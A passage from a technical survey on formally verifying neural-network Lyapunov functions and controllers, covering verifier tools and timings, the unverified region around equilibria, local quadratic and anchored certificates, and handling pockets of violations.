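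In more than one dimension, the band is not a box, so the verifier covers a large box with smaller ones and bounds V and dV/dt on each. A small box passes if the bounds on V show that it lies entirely outside the band, or if the upper bound on dV/dt is negative.

Users need to know whether a tolerance weakens what is proved. In dReal, the tolerance δ can cause false alarms but never a false proof. The example code in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* instead relaxes the decrease condition, proving only that V(f(x)) − 0.9V(x) < 0.000001. This guarantees a decrease only where V ≥ 0.00001, since 0.1V must be at least 0.000001. Below that level, the check can pass even if V rises slightly.

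### Why continuous time is harder

In discrete time, the verifier bounds V(f(x)) − V(x), which involves passing the next state through the network for V. In continuous time, it has to bound

dV/dt = (∂V/∂x1)f1 + (∂V/∂x2)f2 + …,

a sum with one product for each state variable. Both factors in each product vary across the box, and linear functions approximate products poorly.

A mass on a spring with friction shows the effect. Its equations are x1' = x2 and x2' = −x1 − x2, and its energy is V = ½(x1² + x2²). The sum of products is

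x1·x2 + x2·(−x1 − x2) = −x2².

On the box −1 ≤ x1 ≤ 1, 0.5 ≤ x2 ≤ 1.5, this is at most −0.25. But a verifier that bounds the two products separately misses the cancellation between them. Interval arithmetic gives upper bounds of 1.5 for the first and 0.75 for the second, or 2.25 for the total. Even the best linear bounds available from the ranges of the factors give an upper bound of 0.25, so the verifier has to split the box. We can simplify this formula by hand first, but nobody can do that when V is a network with hundreds of weights.

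Bounding the derivatives of the activation functions adds further looseness. The slope of tanh is 1 − tanh², a bell-shaped curve. Older software could bound this curve by combining existing bounds for tanh and for squaring, but Li and colleagues found the results too loose. They instead derived bounding lines directly for the curve. Where it bends in only one direction over the interval, they use a chord on one side and a tangent on the other. Where the bend changes direction within the interval, they use tangents that pass through an endpoint. These lines tighten the bound on each factor but don't remove the looseness that comes from multiplying the factors.

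### Moving the levels during a single run

Even after training against counterexamples, a few small violations usually remain near the two edges of the band. The verifier then has to find a slightly narrower band that passes. Earlier work used bisection, which picks a level, runs the entire verification, and adjusts the level according to the result. Locating one level to within 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1 takes about ten full runs.

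Li and colleagues' algorithm adjusts both levels in a single run:

1. Put the whole box on a list of undecided boxes, and choose starting values for c1 and c2.
2. Take a batch of boxes from the list and compute bounds on V and dV/dt for each one. Remove the boxes that pass.
3. Search the box with the worst bound for a counterexample.
4. If the search finds one, compute its value v = V(x). If v is closer to c1, raise c1 to v + ε, where ε is a small margin. Otherwise lower c2 to v − ε.
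5. Split every box that failed in two, return the halves to the list, and go back to step 2.

The run succeeds when the list is empty. It fails if c1 reaches c2, because then no band is left.

Boxes that have already passed don't need to be checked again. A box passes only if each of its states lies outside the band or has dV/dt < 0. Changing a level in step 4 only narrows the band, so states that were outside it remain outside, and dV/dt doesn't depend on the levels.

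Suppose we run the algorithm on x' = −x + x³ with V = x², c1 = 0.04, c2 = 1.1 and ε = 0.001. Early on, the verifier proves the decrease condition for the interval from 0.2 to 0.55. Later it finds a counterexample at x = 1.02, where V = 1.0404, and lowers c2 to 1.0394. After finding another at x = 1.005, it lowers c2 to about 1.009. This continues until c2 is below 1, the value of V at which dV/dt is zero. The proof for the interval from 0.2 to 0.55 remains valid throughout.

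The search also becomes more effective as the boxes shrink. Li and colleagues note that gradient steps within a small box can find counterexamples that the same method missed when searching the full domain during training.

The rule assumes that violations lie near the edges of the band. If the band runs from 0.01 to 0.99 and the search finds a single violation at V = 0.4, the algorithm raises c1 to just above 0.4. All states below that level become part of the unverified region, even if V decreases at nearly all of them.

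### Running times and dimension

Li and colleagues timed dReal and their extended version of α,β-CROWN on the same continuous-time systems. "Large" and "small" refer to the limit on the control input.

| System | State variables | dReal | α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol oscillator | 2 | 39,265 s | 3.94 s |
| Double integrator | 2 | 359 s | 3.00 s |
| Pendulum, large | 2 | 1,480 s | 3.64 s |
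| Pendulum, small | 2 | 1,709 s | 3.94 s |
| Path tracking, large | 2 | 114 s | 3.77 s |
| Path tracking, small | 2 | 142 s | 3.67 s |
| Cartpole | 4 | No result | 76,443 s |
| Planar quadrotor, thin band only | 6 | Not reported | 209,504 s |

On the six two-variable systems, α,β-CROWN was between 30 and 10,000 times faster than dReal. It took nearly the same time on each, about four seconds, while dReal's time varied by a factor of about 350. On the four-variable cartpole, α,β-CROWN took 21 hours, about ten times as long as training the controller and V, which took about two hours.

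The quadrotor run took 58 hours and covered only the band from V = 0.2 to V = 0.20001. If V decreases throughout this band, no trajectory can cross it outwards, so the set V ≤ 0.2 is forward invariant. This is a useful safety property, but it does not establish convergence, because a quadrotor could circle inside the set forever without contradicting the proof. Based on gradient search, Li and colleagues report a band for this system from V = 0.096 to V = 0.89, which is 79,400 times as wide, but they did not obtain a formal proof for that band or for the other six-variable systems.

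The number of boxes multiplies with each new variable. Cutting every side of a box in half produces 4 boxes in two dimensions and 64 in six. Cutting each side into five pieces, the number that intervals needed in the one-dimensional example, would produce 15,625 boxes in six dimensions. Branch and bound splits only where it has to, so real counts can be far lower, but the looser bounds on sums of products in continuous time increase them again. A very thin band doesn't avoid the problem, because in six dimensions it is still almost a five-dimensional surface that boxes have to cover.

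Verifiers can do more in discrete time than in continuous time for systems of the same dimension. Yang and colleagues certified a full sublevel set for a discrete-time quadrotor with six variables, which Li and colleagues could not do for their continuous-time version. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the region Li and colleagues report is more than 150,000 times larger than Yang and colleagues' region.

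### Hyperplanes and higher derivatives

Two recent methods reduce the looseness in different ways. Hyperlyve, the verifier by Wayment, Yarbrough and colleagues, requires V to be a ReLU network with one hidden layer. Each hidden unit switches on or off at a hyperplane, and these hyperplanes divide the state space into polytopes. The slope of V is constant within each polytope, so dV/dt is a fixed weighted sum of the dynamics there, which removes the products of two varying factors. Checking that V is positive is even simpler because V is linear on each polytope, so its smallest value is at a corner.

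For the system xi' = −xi³, Hyperlyve took 1.2 seconds in two dimensions and 115 seconds in ten, compared with 4.7 and 740 seconds for α,β-CROWN. This system is easier than its ten dimensions suggest because no variable affects any other and there is no controller. A pair of coupled oscillators with four variables is a harder test. Hyperlyve verified an 80-unit V with 876,655 polytopes in 25 minutes, while α,β-CROWN had proved nothing when it reached its two-hour limit. On a 50-unit network, Hyperlyve found three counterexamples in 390 seconds. α,β-CROWN explored 136 million nodes on the last part of that problem without resolving it.

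Hyperlyve's proof has a serious gap. Hyperlyve searches for the largest dV/dt in each polytope with an optimiser that samples states and improves them locally. This optimiser is certain to find the true maximum only as the number of samples goes to infinity. Any counterexample it finds is real up to numerical error, but "verified" means only that a good search found no violation of the decrease condition. Wayment and colleagues suggest that future work replace the optimiser with a formal method.

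The number of polytopes also limits the method. Eighty hyperplanes create at most about 1.7 million polytopes in four dimensions, but up to 326 million in six. At the speed of the 25-minute run, 326 million polytopes would take about six and a half days, even if each took no longer in six dimensions than in four.

Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026), in *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*, keep smooth networks and use more information about their curvature. They build V with a known bound on its slope and use this to derive bounds on its second and third derivatives. On each box, the verifier then expands the condition as a Taylor series around the centre and bounds the remainder.

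Bounds that use higher derivatives can require far fewer boxes because their error shrinks faster as the boxes get smaller. Halving a box's width roughly halves the error of an interval bound, but it cuts the error to a quarter for a bound based on second derivatives and to an eighth for one based on third derivatives. Suppose the errors equal the width, its square and its cube, and the proof needs an error below 0.01 everywhere in a six-dimensional cube with sides of length 1. The widths would have to be about 0.01, 0.1 and 0.215, which would require roughly 10¹², 10⁶ and 10⁴ boxes.

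Wei and colleagues tested the method on six systems, including the cartpole, the planar quadrotor and a robot arm. The method makes the network less flexible. They argue that V loses little flexibility, because a Lyapunov function stays valid when multiplied by a positive constant, and a small enough constant brings its slope under any limit. This argument does not apply to the controller, for which they allow a larger limit.

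### The 2026 verification competition

Independent comparisons are more informative than authors' own timings. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports results for 13 tools on hardware of equal cost. One benchmark, on Lyapunov stability, has 80 instances. In each, a tool checks whether the Lyapunov condition holds in a randomly chosen band for a six-variable planar quadrotor.

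Only two tools solved any instance that required a proof:

| Tool | Proved | Counterexamples found | Solved out of 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 68 | 12 | 80 |
| Vibecheck | 68 | 12 | 80 |
| NNV | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 8 | 8 |

Vibecheck is a new verifier built by researchers at Stony Brook University over two months using the AI coding tool Claude Code. It combines linear bounds, mixed-integer programming and branch and bound, and came second overall.

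The time limits for all 80 instances totaled 0.6 hours, an average of about 27 seconds each. That is far less than the 58 hours for Li and colleagues' quadrotor, but the benchmark is much easier. A small ReLU network replaces the quadrotor's equations, so there are no sines or cosines. The problem has only 275 parameters, and the training method behind it works in discrete time. The team that develops α,β-CROWN also proposed the benchmark, though Vibecheck's equal score suggests that it isn't tailored to one tool.

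A second benchmark, cersyve, covers control tasks with two to six state variables. It tests safety certificates, which must show that the system stays within its constraints but need not show that it converges. Three tools (α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and NeuralSAT) solved all 12 instances, proving six and finding counterexamples for the other six. The Lyapunov benchmark also has no systems with more than six state variables.

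### When a proof misses the real system

A completed proof covers the equations that the verifier received, in the region that the user specified. The real machine can differ from both.

The simplest error is a controller that fails to keep the system at its target, like the double integrator controller with its offset of 0.3733. Li and colleagues found that none of the models released with the same training method gave the correct input at the equilibrium. For the Van der Pol oscillator, u(0) was −0.0633 instead of zero. If the input stayed at −0.0633 near the origin, the oscillator's resting point would move from the origin to x1 = −0.0633.

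They found a related mistake in Chang and colleagues' code, which forces u(0) = 0 for every system. This is right for an upright pendulum but wrong for a vehicle following a circle. In Li and colleagues' equations, a vehicle exactly on the path needs u = l/r, where l is the vehicle's length and r is the circle's radius. With u = 0, the vehicle drives straight and leaves the path.

If the target isn't an equilibrium, the decrease condition fails near it, but a check that excludes a neighbourhood of the target can miss this. Such a check may still prove that trajectories reach the neighbourhood, but the claim that they converge to the target is false.

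Li and colleagues' formula, u(x) = c·tanh(N(x) − N(x*) + tanh⁻¹(u*/c)), where N is the network and c is the input limit, gives exactly u* at the target x*, but u* itself must be correct. For their twelve-variable quadrotor, they print the hover thrust per rotor as 0.486 × 9.81/4 = 1.190325, but the correct result is 1.191915. If the code uses the printed number, the four rotors together produce 0.00636 newtons less than the weight, and the quadrotor at its target accelerates downwards at about 0.013 m/s². The code may well compute the value correctly, in which case this is only a misprint.

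Rounding can also cause errors, because the proof is for real numbers but computers often use 32-bit arithmetic, which keeps about seven significant digits. Near 0.2, 32-bit numbers are about 0.000000015 apart, so a band of width 0.00001 spans only about 670 of them. Close to the equilibrium, the decrease in V can be smaller than the rounding error, so Wayment and colleagues leave out a small cube there. Some tools account for rounding in their bounds, as PyRAT does when it runs on an ordinary processor.

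Rounding affects counterexamples too. In earlier competitions, a tool could receive credit for a counterexample that satisfied the constraints only approximately, even if another tool had correctly proved that none existed. Ladner and colleagues describe a stricter rule for 2026, under which a counterexample overrules a proof only if it exactly satisfies every constraint when the organisers run the network in a fixed software environment. A violation very close to zero can still appear on one machine but not another.

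The verifiers can also have bugs. The competition recorded 94 incorrect results or missing counterexamples for NeuralSAT and one for α,β-CROWN, out of more than 3,000 instances. In the longer term, the organisers want tools to produce proofs that separate software can check.

Finally, the model of the machine is never exact. In the competition's Lyapunov benchmark, for example, the proof applies to a network that imitates a quadrotor. Wei and colleagues address this by adding an unknown disturbance to the dynamics. If the disturbance has size at most e(x) and acts directly on the state, the decrease condition becomes

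∇V(x)·f(x) + |∇V(x)|·e(x) < 0,

where |∇V(x)| is the length of the slope vector. The second term is the most that the disturbance can add to dV/dt.

For x' = −x + x³ with a disturbance of at most 0.05 and V = x², the decrease condition is −2x² + 2x⁴ + 0.1|x| < 0, which holds for |x| between about 0.051 and 0.973. The guaranteed starting set shrinks only slightly, from |x| < 1 to |x| < 0.973. But the disturbance can hold the state away from the origin indefinitely, so the proof guarantees only that the state ends up within about 0.051 of it.

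## The unverified region around the equilibrium

A verifier can prove the decrease condition over most of a sublevel set and still fail close to the equilibrium, even if the controller works perfectly there. Most certificates therefore leave out a small neighbourhood of the equilibrium, which Li and colleagues call the "unverifiable hole". The shape of the hole determines what the rest of the proof implies about trajectories that reach it.

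### Why the check fails near the target

For x' = −x + x³ with V = x², the derivative dV/dt = −2x² + 2x⁴ is negative near 0, but it shrinks with the square of the distance. Suppose the verifier's upper bound exceeds the true value by a constant error of 0.001. The bound is then

−2x² + 2x⁴ + 0.001,

which is positive for |x| below about 0.0224. Inside that radius the verifier cannot decide the sign, although V does decrease there. More generally, if dV/dt is about −a|x|² near the equilibrium and the error is e, the undecided radius is about

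r = √(e/a).

Making the error a hundred times smaller makes the radius only ten times smaller.

Branch and bound reduces the error by splitting boxes, but it doesn't remove the hole. On the interval from h to 2h, interval arithmetic gives dV/dt ≤ −2h² + 32h⁴, which is negative for every h below 0.25. The intervals from 0.1 to 0.2, from 0.05 to 0.1 and so on therefore all pass, but each one only halves the remaining gap, so reaching 0 would take infinitely many. An interval that contains 0 can never pass, because dV/dt is zero at that point. In practice, the intervals eventually stop passing as they get closer to 0, because rounding errors and solver tolerances don't shrink with the boxes.

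A learned V can also have real violations near the target. Li and colleagues compute V by passing a network's output through a sigmoid, which is always positive, so V(0) is never exactly zero. They give this as the reason counterexamples near the origin are unavoidable. But the offset alone is harmless, because adding a constant to V doesn't change dV/dt. The violations arise when the minimum of V isn't exactly at the target, because the slope ∇V(0) is then usually not zero. Close to the target, dV/dt is approximately ∇V(0)·Ax, where A is the matrix of the linearised closed loop. This expression changes sign when x does, so V rises on one side of the target.

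For example, V = (x − 0.01)² has its minimum at 0.01 instead of 0. Its derivative is −2x(x − 0.01)(1 − x²), which is positive for x between 0 and 0.01, so no verifier can prove a decrease there. At these points, V is below V(0) = 0.0001, so the hole V ≤ c1 contains them if c1 is slightly above 0.0001. During training, Li and colleagues likewise set the inner level just above V(0).

### Removing a ball or a sublevel set

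The simplest way to exclude the neighbourhood of the equilibrium is to skip a small ball or box around it during verification. Yang and colleagues, for example, use a box. If V decreases everywhere else in the sublevel set, every trajectory reaches the skipped region, but it may leave again and travel far before returning.

Suppose V = x1² + 100x2² and the verifier excludes the disc of radius 0.1 around the equilibrium. Motion inside the disc is unrestricted, so a trajectory could leave it at (0, 0.1), where V = 1. V must decrease outside the disc, but the region where V < 1 is an ellipse that extends to x1 = ±1. The state could move just inside the edge of this ellipse almost to (1, 0), return to the disc, leave at the top again and repeat this loop forever. It would keep reaching a distance of almost ten times the disc's radius from the equilibrium, even though V decreases everywhere the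 verifier checked.

The check does guarantee that trajectories stay in the smallest sublevel set containing the ball, as long as this set lies within the verified region. In this example, the set is the ellipse V ≤ 1, which has ten times the area of the disc. Li and colleagues avoid this step by removing a sublevel set V ≤ c1 instead of a ball.

### Theorem 3.1 and its proof

Let Ω be the box that the verifier checks, and let 0 < c1 < c2. Li and colleagues' Theorem 3.1 has two conditions:

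- ∇V(x)·f(x) < 0 for every x in Ω with c1 ≤ V(x) ≤ c2.
- f(x)·n(x) < 0 for every x on the boundary of Ω with V(x) ≤ c2, where n(x) is the outward normal.

Under the theorem's assumptions, the sets V ≤ c1 and V ≤ c2 are both forward invariant, and every trajectory starting in V ≤ c2 enters V ≤ c1 in finite time. As before, both sets include only states in Ω.

The proof has four steps.

1. V falls in the band. By the mean value theorem, the change in V over a time t equals t times the value of dV/dt at some moment in between, which is negative.
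2. No trajectory leaves the outer set, because V falls on the level V = c2 and the flow points inwards on the faces of the box, as explained earlier.
3. Every trajectory reaches the inner set. As in the earlier convergence proof, dV/dt is at most some negative number −m on the closed band, so a trajectory must reach V = c1 within (c2 − c1)/m.
4. No trajectory leaves the inner set. For any small ε > 0, the argument in step 2 also shows that V ≤ c1 + ε is forward invariant. If a trajectory from the inner set ever reached c1 + ε', it would have left the set V ≤ c1 + ε for some smaller ε, which is impossible.

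For x' = −x + x³ with V = x², c1 = 0.04 and c2 = 0.81, V decreases most slowly in the band at V = 0.04, where it falls at a rate of 0.0768. Every trajectory that starts in the band therefore enters the inner set within (0.81 − 0.04)/0.0768, or about 10 units of time. The exact solution takes at most about 2.3 units.

Step 3 requires the condition to hold on the level V = c1. The formula printed in the paper covers only V > c1, although the text below it describes the closed band. The difference matters in the system x' = 0.2 − x with V = x² and c1 = 0.04. V decreases wherever V > 0.04, but a trajectory from 0.9 follows x = 0.2 + 0.7e^(−t) and never reaches 0.2, where V = c1. Li and colleagues' version of the step states only that V would decrease indefinitely, which doesn't rule out V levelling off toward c1. A verifier can fix this with little extra work by including the level V = c1 in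 its check.

### What can happen inside the inner set

Theorem 3.1 guarantees convergence to a set, but a region of attraction requires convergence to a point. Once a trajectory has entered V ≤ c1, the theorem guarantees only that it stays there.

A trajectory that enters the unverified region may circle the equilibrium without converging to it. In polar coordinates, let r' = −r(r² − 0.01), with the angle increasing at a constant rate. Along trajectories, V = r² has derivative −2r²(r² − 0.01), which is negative for every r above 0.1, so the check passes with c1 = 0.02 and any larger c2. But the equilibrium at the origin is unstable, and every trajectory that starts elsewhere approaches the circle r = 0.1 and keeps going around the origin.

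A trajectory may also settle at the wrong point. Suppose a controller with a small offset produces x' = −x + x³ + 0.01. With V = x², the check passes between c1 = 0.0002 and c2 = 0.81, but trajectories that start there settle near x = 0.01 because the target, x = 0, isn't an equilibrium.

Li and colleagues argue that a small enough hole is acceptable for most practical purposes. The holes they could measure took up less than 0.1% of the certified region, and their argument is reasonable if the machine only has to stay near its target. The hole's size must then be judged in physical units, because a drone that circles within a millimetre of its target is acceptable, but one that circles within a metre may not be.

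### Counting the pieces

The inner set might also have several separate pieces, as in the earlier example x' = −x(x − 1)(x − 2). In that example, the outer set, V ≤ 0.9, also has two pieces, because V is about 1 halfway between the stable equilibria at 0 and 2.

If V is smooth and the band lies inside the box, the inner and outer sublevel sets have the same number of pieces, because strict decrease rules out critical points of V in the band. At a critical point ∇V = 0, so dV/dt = ∇V·f = 0, which violates strict decrease. As the level falls from c2 to c1, a piece of the sublevel set can split or disappear only at a critical point.

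If the outer set touches the faces of the box, we can use the trajectories instead. By Theorem 3.1, there is a time T after which every trajectory from the outer set is in the inner set. Suppose one connected piece of the outer set contained two connected pieces of the inner set, A and B. The motion is continuous, so after time T it has carried the whole outer piece into a single inner piece, say A. But trajectories that start in B never leave B, which is a contradiction.

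The target cannot lie in the band, because dV/dt = 0 at an equilibrium. So if the outer set is connected and contains the target, the inner set is also connected and contains the target. The condition on the outer set is easy to check with a plot in two dimensions, but in six it requires a proof or a form of V that guarantees connected sublevel sets. Even if the inner set is connected, trajectories could still circle inside it.

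### Closing the hole with a quadratic function

Near the target, the closed loop is almost linear, and a stable linear system has a quadratic Lyapunov function. Liu and colleagues use this to prove convergence inside the hole. They write

x' = Ax + g(x),

where A is the matrix of derivatives of f at the origin and g is the remainder, which shrinks faster than |x|. They choose a positive definite matrix Q, often the identity, and solve the Lyapunov equation PA + AᵀP = −Q for P. For V_P = xᵀPx, this gives

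dV_P/dt = −xᵀQx + 2xᵀPg(x).

The first term is at most −λ|x|², where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of Q, so it suffices to show that 2xᵀPg(x) ≤ r|x|² for some r slightly below λ. But both sides of this inequality vanish at the origin, so dReal may again report a false counterexample there.

Liu and colleagues remove the vanishing factor by hand. By the mean value theorem, g(x) is an average of Dg(tx)·x over t from 0 to 1, where Dg is the matrix of derivatives of g. On an ellipsoid V_P ≤ c, it is therefore enough to prove

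2‖P·Dg(x)‖ ≤ r.

At the origin, the left side is 0 and the right side is close to λ, so the inequality holds by a wide margin, whereas the original inequality had no margin there.

For x' = −x + x³, we have A = −1, g = x³ and Dg = 3x². With Q = 1, the Lyapunov equation gives P = ½, and with r = 0.9999 the condition is 3x² ≤ 0.9999, or |x| ≤ 0.577. A single interval calculation proves the condition on all of [−0.577, 0.577], including the origin. The true region of attraction is (−1, 1), so this method verifies a smaller region, but with a margin that doesn't vanish.

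Two more inequalities connect this small region to the learned function:

- If c1 ≤ V(x) ≤ c2, then dV/dt ≤ −ε for a fixed ε > 0.
- If V(x) ≤ c1, then V_P(x) ≤ c.

If the set V ≤ c2 also does not touch the boundary of the box, every trajectory starting in it converges to the target. The trajectory first reaches V ≤ c1, which lies inside the ellipsoid V_P ≤ c, and V_P guarantees convergence from there.

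The learned V may have its minimum away from the equilibrium. For V = (x − 0.01)² and c1 = 0.001, the inner set runs from about −0.022 to 0.042. This set contains real violations of the decrease condition for V, but it lies well inside |x| ≤ 0.577, where V_P decreases.

*LyZNet* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2024) builds this method into a software tool and adds an intermediate step. After verifying the small ellipsoid, the tool uses V_P again to find a larger ellipsoid from which every trajectory reaches the small one. The inner set of the learned V then only has to fit inside the larger ellipsoid. In our example, V_P decreases along trajectories out to |x| = 1, so the larger ellipsoid can cover almost the whole region of attraction.

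Sometimes the local check alone is enough. Liu and colleagues' pendulum example has a linear controller without a torque limit, and dReal verified it over the entire state space within a millisecond. Readers can confirm the result by hand. The only nonzero entry of Dg is cos(x1) − 1, which lies between −2 and 0, and with their gains the largest value of 2‖P·Dg‖ is about 0.975, just below the limit of 0.9999.

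For a system with ten variables, the local check in LyZNet took 0.19 seconds on the box from −1 to 1 in each variable and 4.3 seconds on the box from −4 to 4. On the box from −10 to 10, it had returned no result after 12 hours. Splitting the system into five coupled pairs of variables cut the time for the largest box to about two seconds. Covering the unverified region around the equilibrium needs only a small box, so the local check is unlikely to be the bottleneck.

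### Certifying a removed ball

A local certificate also makes it safe to remove a ball. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* scales the state so that the domain becomes the cube [−1, 1]ⁿ, removes a ball of radius σ around the target and verifies the rest with dReal. The paper then linearises the closed loop, finds a quadratic function zᵀPz by convex optimisation, and bounds the remainder using second derivatives. If Hᵢ is the largest norm of the matrix of second derivatives of the i-th component of f, and Pᵢ is the i-th row of P, then

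d(zᵀPz)/dt ≤ −(λ − K|z|)|z|², with K = Σ‖Pᵢ‖Hᵢ,

where λ is again the smallest eigenvalue of Q. The right side is negative for 0 < |z| < λ/K. The largest ellipsoid that fits inside this radius is forward invariant. The removed ball lies inside the ellipsoid if

σ < (λ/K)·√(λmin(P)/λmax(P)),

where λmin(P) and λmax(P) are the smallest and largest eigenvalues of P. A trajectory that enters the ball then never leaves the ellipsoid and converges to the target.

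| System | Removed radius σ | Largest radius allowed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lorenz system with control | 0.1 | 0.8277 | 8.3 |
| Magnetic levitation | 0.04 | 0.0617 | 1.5 |

The check has two gaps. The paper estimates each Hᵢ by taking the maximum over many samples, so the bound on the remainder isn't proved. It also samples only inside the removed ball but applies the result to the larger radius λ/K.

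Our one-dimensional example shows how the second gap can produce too large a radius. For x' = −x + x³, the optimisation gives P = 1 and λ = 2. The second derivative is 6x, so its absolute value is at most 0.6 for |x| ≤ 0.1. According to the formula, the decrease is then guaranteed out to 2/0.6, or about 3.3, but the true limit is 1. If we instead take the maximum over the same radius R where we apply the formula, the condition becomes R < 2/(6R), which gives a valid but smaller radius of 0.577.

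The equations of motion in the paper's two examples are quadratic, so the second derivatives vary only through the controller, and the error may be small. The Lorenz result would still hold if K were eight times the estimate, but the levitation result would fail if K were 55% larger than estimated. Bounding the second derivatives with interval arithmetic, over a ball large enough to contain the ellipsoid, would close both gaps.

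### Building the local decrease into V

These methods use a separate quadratic function near the target because the learned V is unreliable there. Another option is to restrict the form of V so that it always decreases near the target.

Bechihi and Kapnopoulos use V = (φ(x) − φ(0))² + xᵀP_θx, where φ is a network with one hidden layer. They calculate P_θ from the network's weights so that it cancels the quadratic part of the first term and replaces it with α times a valid quadratic Lyapunov function. Near the origin, dV/dt is then −α|x|² plus smaller terms. Bounds on the weights and on the derivatives of f give a radius within which the smaller terms cannot change the sign, and dReal skips the ball of that radius. Since V itself decreases inside the ball, the proof needs no second function and no inclusion. In the experiments, dReal skips a ball of radius 0.0001, so the proof is complete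 only if the calculated radius is at least that large.

The anchored networks of Liu (2026), in *Universal Approximation of Maximal Lyapunov Functions with Anchored Neural Networks*, use multiplication instead. Starting from a certified local Lyapunov function V_p, the anchor, they set

H(x) = V_p(x)·e^(N(x) − N(0)),

where N is an ordinary tanh network. The exponential is always positive, so H is zero only at the origin, whatever the weights are. Its derivative is

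dH/dt = e^(N(x) − N(0))·(dV_p/dt + V_p·∇N·f).

As x approaches the origin, the term with ∇N shrinks faster than dV_p/dt by a factor of |x|. Therefore, for every choice of weights, H decreases in some neighbourhood of the origin.

The size of this neighbourhood depends on how steep N is. For x' = −x + x³, take V_p = x²/2 and N(x) = sx as a simple stand-in for the network. Then

dH/dt = −x²e^(sx)(1 + sx/2)(1 − x²).

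With s = 10, H decreases within 0.2 of the origin but rises just beyond −0.2. With s = 1,000, the guaranteed radius is only 0.002.

When the linear part of f is stable, Liu also avoids the vanishing margin by having the verifier bound the relative rate (dH/dt)/H instead of dH/dt. In the example, this rate is −2(1 + sx/2)(1 − x²), which tends to −2 at the origin. A formula based on bounds on the slope of N and the remainder of f covers a small ball around the origin, and the verifier checks the rest of the region. For s = 10, the formula gives a ball of radius 0.186, close to the true limit of 0.2.

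The anchor need not be quadratic. Liu's theory requires f to equal a homogeneous part of some degree d, which scales by k^d when x is scaled by any k > 0, plus smaller terms. The origin must also be asymptotically stable under the homogeneous part alone, meaning that nearby trajectories stay close to the origin and converge to it. The theory therefore covers x' = −x³, where d = 3. For such systems the verifier also divides the relative rate by |x|^(d−1), so the margin again doesn't vanish.

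Liu certified sublevel sets for two systems with two variables. For the model of two connected generators, α,β-CROWN took 20 seconds on a GPU and dReal took 1,045 seconds with 48 parallel jobs. For the other system, whose lowest-order terms are cubic and whose cubic part has no polynomial Lyapunov function, α,β-CROWN took 53 seconds and dReal took 346. Liu tested a third system, with ten variables, only by sampling. About half of 1,048,576 random states lay in the proposed set, and all of those passed. So did all 262,144 states sampled at distances between 10⁻¹² and 10⁻³ from the origin, where an ordinary check of dV/dt would be useless. Liu presents this as numerical evidence, not a certificate. None of the three examples includes a learned controller. Training one jointly would be harder, because the anchor depends on how the closed loop behaves near the target and would need rechecking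 whenever the controller changes.

### When the local certificates fail

All of these methods require the target to be an exact equilibrium, so they correctly reject a controller with an offset. They also require f to be differentiable, or twice differentiable if they use second derivatives. They therefore do not apply to a ReLU controller that is not differentiable at the target.

The quadratic certificates, including the one built into Bechihi and Kapnopoulos's V, need every eigenvalue of A to have a negative real part. For x' = −x³, every trajectory converges, although slowly, but A is 0 and the Lyapunov equation becomes 0 = −Q, which has no solution. Anchored networks work for this system but not for x1' = −x1, x2' = −x2³. The leading part of the second system is (−x1, 0), which keeps x2 constant, so no suitable anchor exists. Every trajectory of this system also converges, which can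 be proved by hand with V = x1² + x2².

A local certificate can also be too small to cover the hole. For example, x' = −0.01x + x³ has the region of attraction |x| < 0.1. The Lyapunov equation gives P = 50, and the local condition holds for |x| up to about 0.0577. With V = x², a constant error of 0.000045 in the verifier's bounds leaves a hole of radius about 0.0585, slightly too large for the local region to cover. For x' = −x + x³, the same error leaves a hole of radius 0.005 inside a local region of radius 0.577. Slow convergence near the equilibrium enlarges the hole, and here it also shrinks the local region. Tighter bounds can fix this by shrinking the hole, or LyZNet's intermediate step can fix it by enlarging the local region.

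## Violations elsewhere in the sublevel set

A check can also fail far from the equilibrium, in the middle of the band. A pocket is a connected set of states in the band where the decrease condition fails or the verifier reached no decision.

An undecided pocket may contain no violation. *Certifying Lyapunov Stability of Black-Box Nonlinear Systems via Counterexample Guided Synthesis* (Hsieh, Waga and Suenaga, 2025) describes a tool that verifies systems from sampled velocities and a bound on how quickly the velocity changes, without using the systems' equations. For a pendulum with a neural controller, the tool stopped after 78,182 samples without proving or refuting its candidate V. dReal, given the full equations, confirmed that V was valid.

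### Excluding a pocket by level

Li and colleagues' algorithm responds to a violation by lowering c2 below it or raising c1 above it, whatever the size of the pocket.

Suppose V = x1² + x2², the band runs from c1 = 0.01 to c2 = 1, and a pocket of violations fills a disc of radius 0.01 around (0.8, 0). The pocket covers 0.01% of the unit disc, and V within it ranges from 0.79² ≈ 0.624 to 0.81² ≈ 0.656. Lowering c2 to 0.624 discards 37.6% of the area. Raising c1 to 0.656 keeps the outer set but leaves 65.6% of it unverified. In six dimensions, a ball of the same radius takes up 10⁻¹² of the unit ball, but lowering c2 to 0.624 discards 1 − 0.79⁶, or 76%, of the volume.

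Checking two bands, from 0.01 to 0.624 and from 0.656 to 1, recovers part of the guarantee. Every trajectory from the outer band then reaches V = 0.656, and every trajectory that reaches 0.624 continues to 0.01. A trajectory can fail to reach 0.01 only if it stays forever in the thin shell between the two bands. Since V decreases everywhere in the shell outside the pocket, that trajectory would have to settle in or beside the pocket, or keep returning to it.

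Methods that certify a whole box can lose even more certified area to a failing cell. Ledesma Martin and Pauli require every cell of the training box to pass. One of their five pendulum runs with a convex network did not pass within 15 minutes, so they recorded its certified area as zero. Whole-box checks like this one are stricter than necessary if the failing cell lies outside the final sublevel set.

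### Excluding a pocket by cube

Bechihi and Kapnopoulos build their estimate from small cubes, one around each grid point that passed during training. The cubes are as wide as the grid step, so they leave no gaps. dReal checks all of them in parallel. If dReal cannot rule out a violation in a cube, they remove that cube's grid point and every grid point where V is higher.

This is still exclusion by level, but it doesn't need repeated runs to find the level. But the remaining cubes don't form a sublevel set. Suppose V = x1² + x2², the cubes are 0.1 wide, and dReal finds a violation at (0.81, 0.05), where V is 0.659. The failing cube has its centre at (0.85, 0.05), where V is 0.725. The cube centred at (0.35, 0.75) stays because V is 0.685 there, but V is 0.80 at its outer corner, (0.4, 0.8). A trajectory from that corner could turn towards the violation without V rising. The safe choice is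 the largest sublevel set that fits inside the remaining cubes, which here is V < 0.64.

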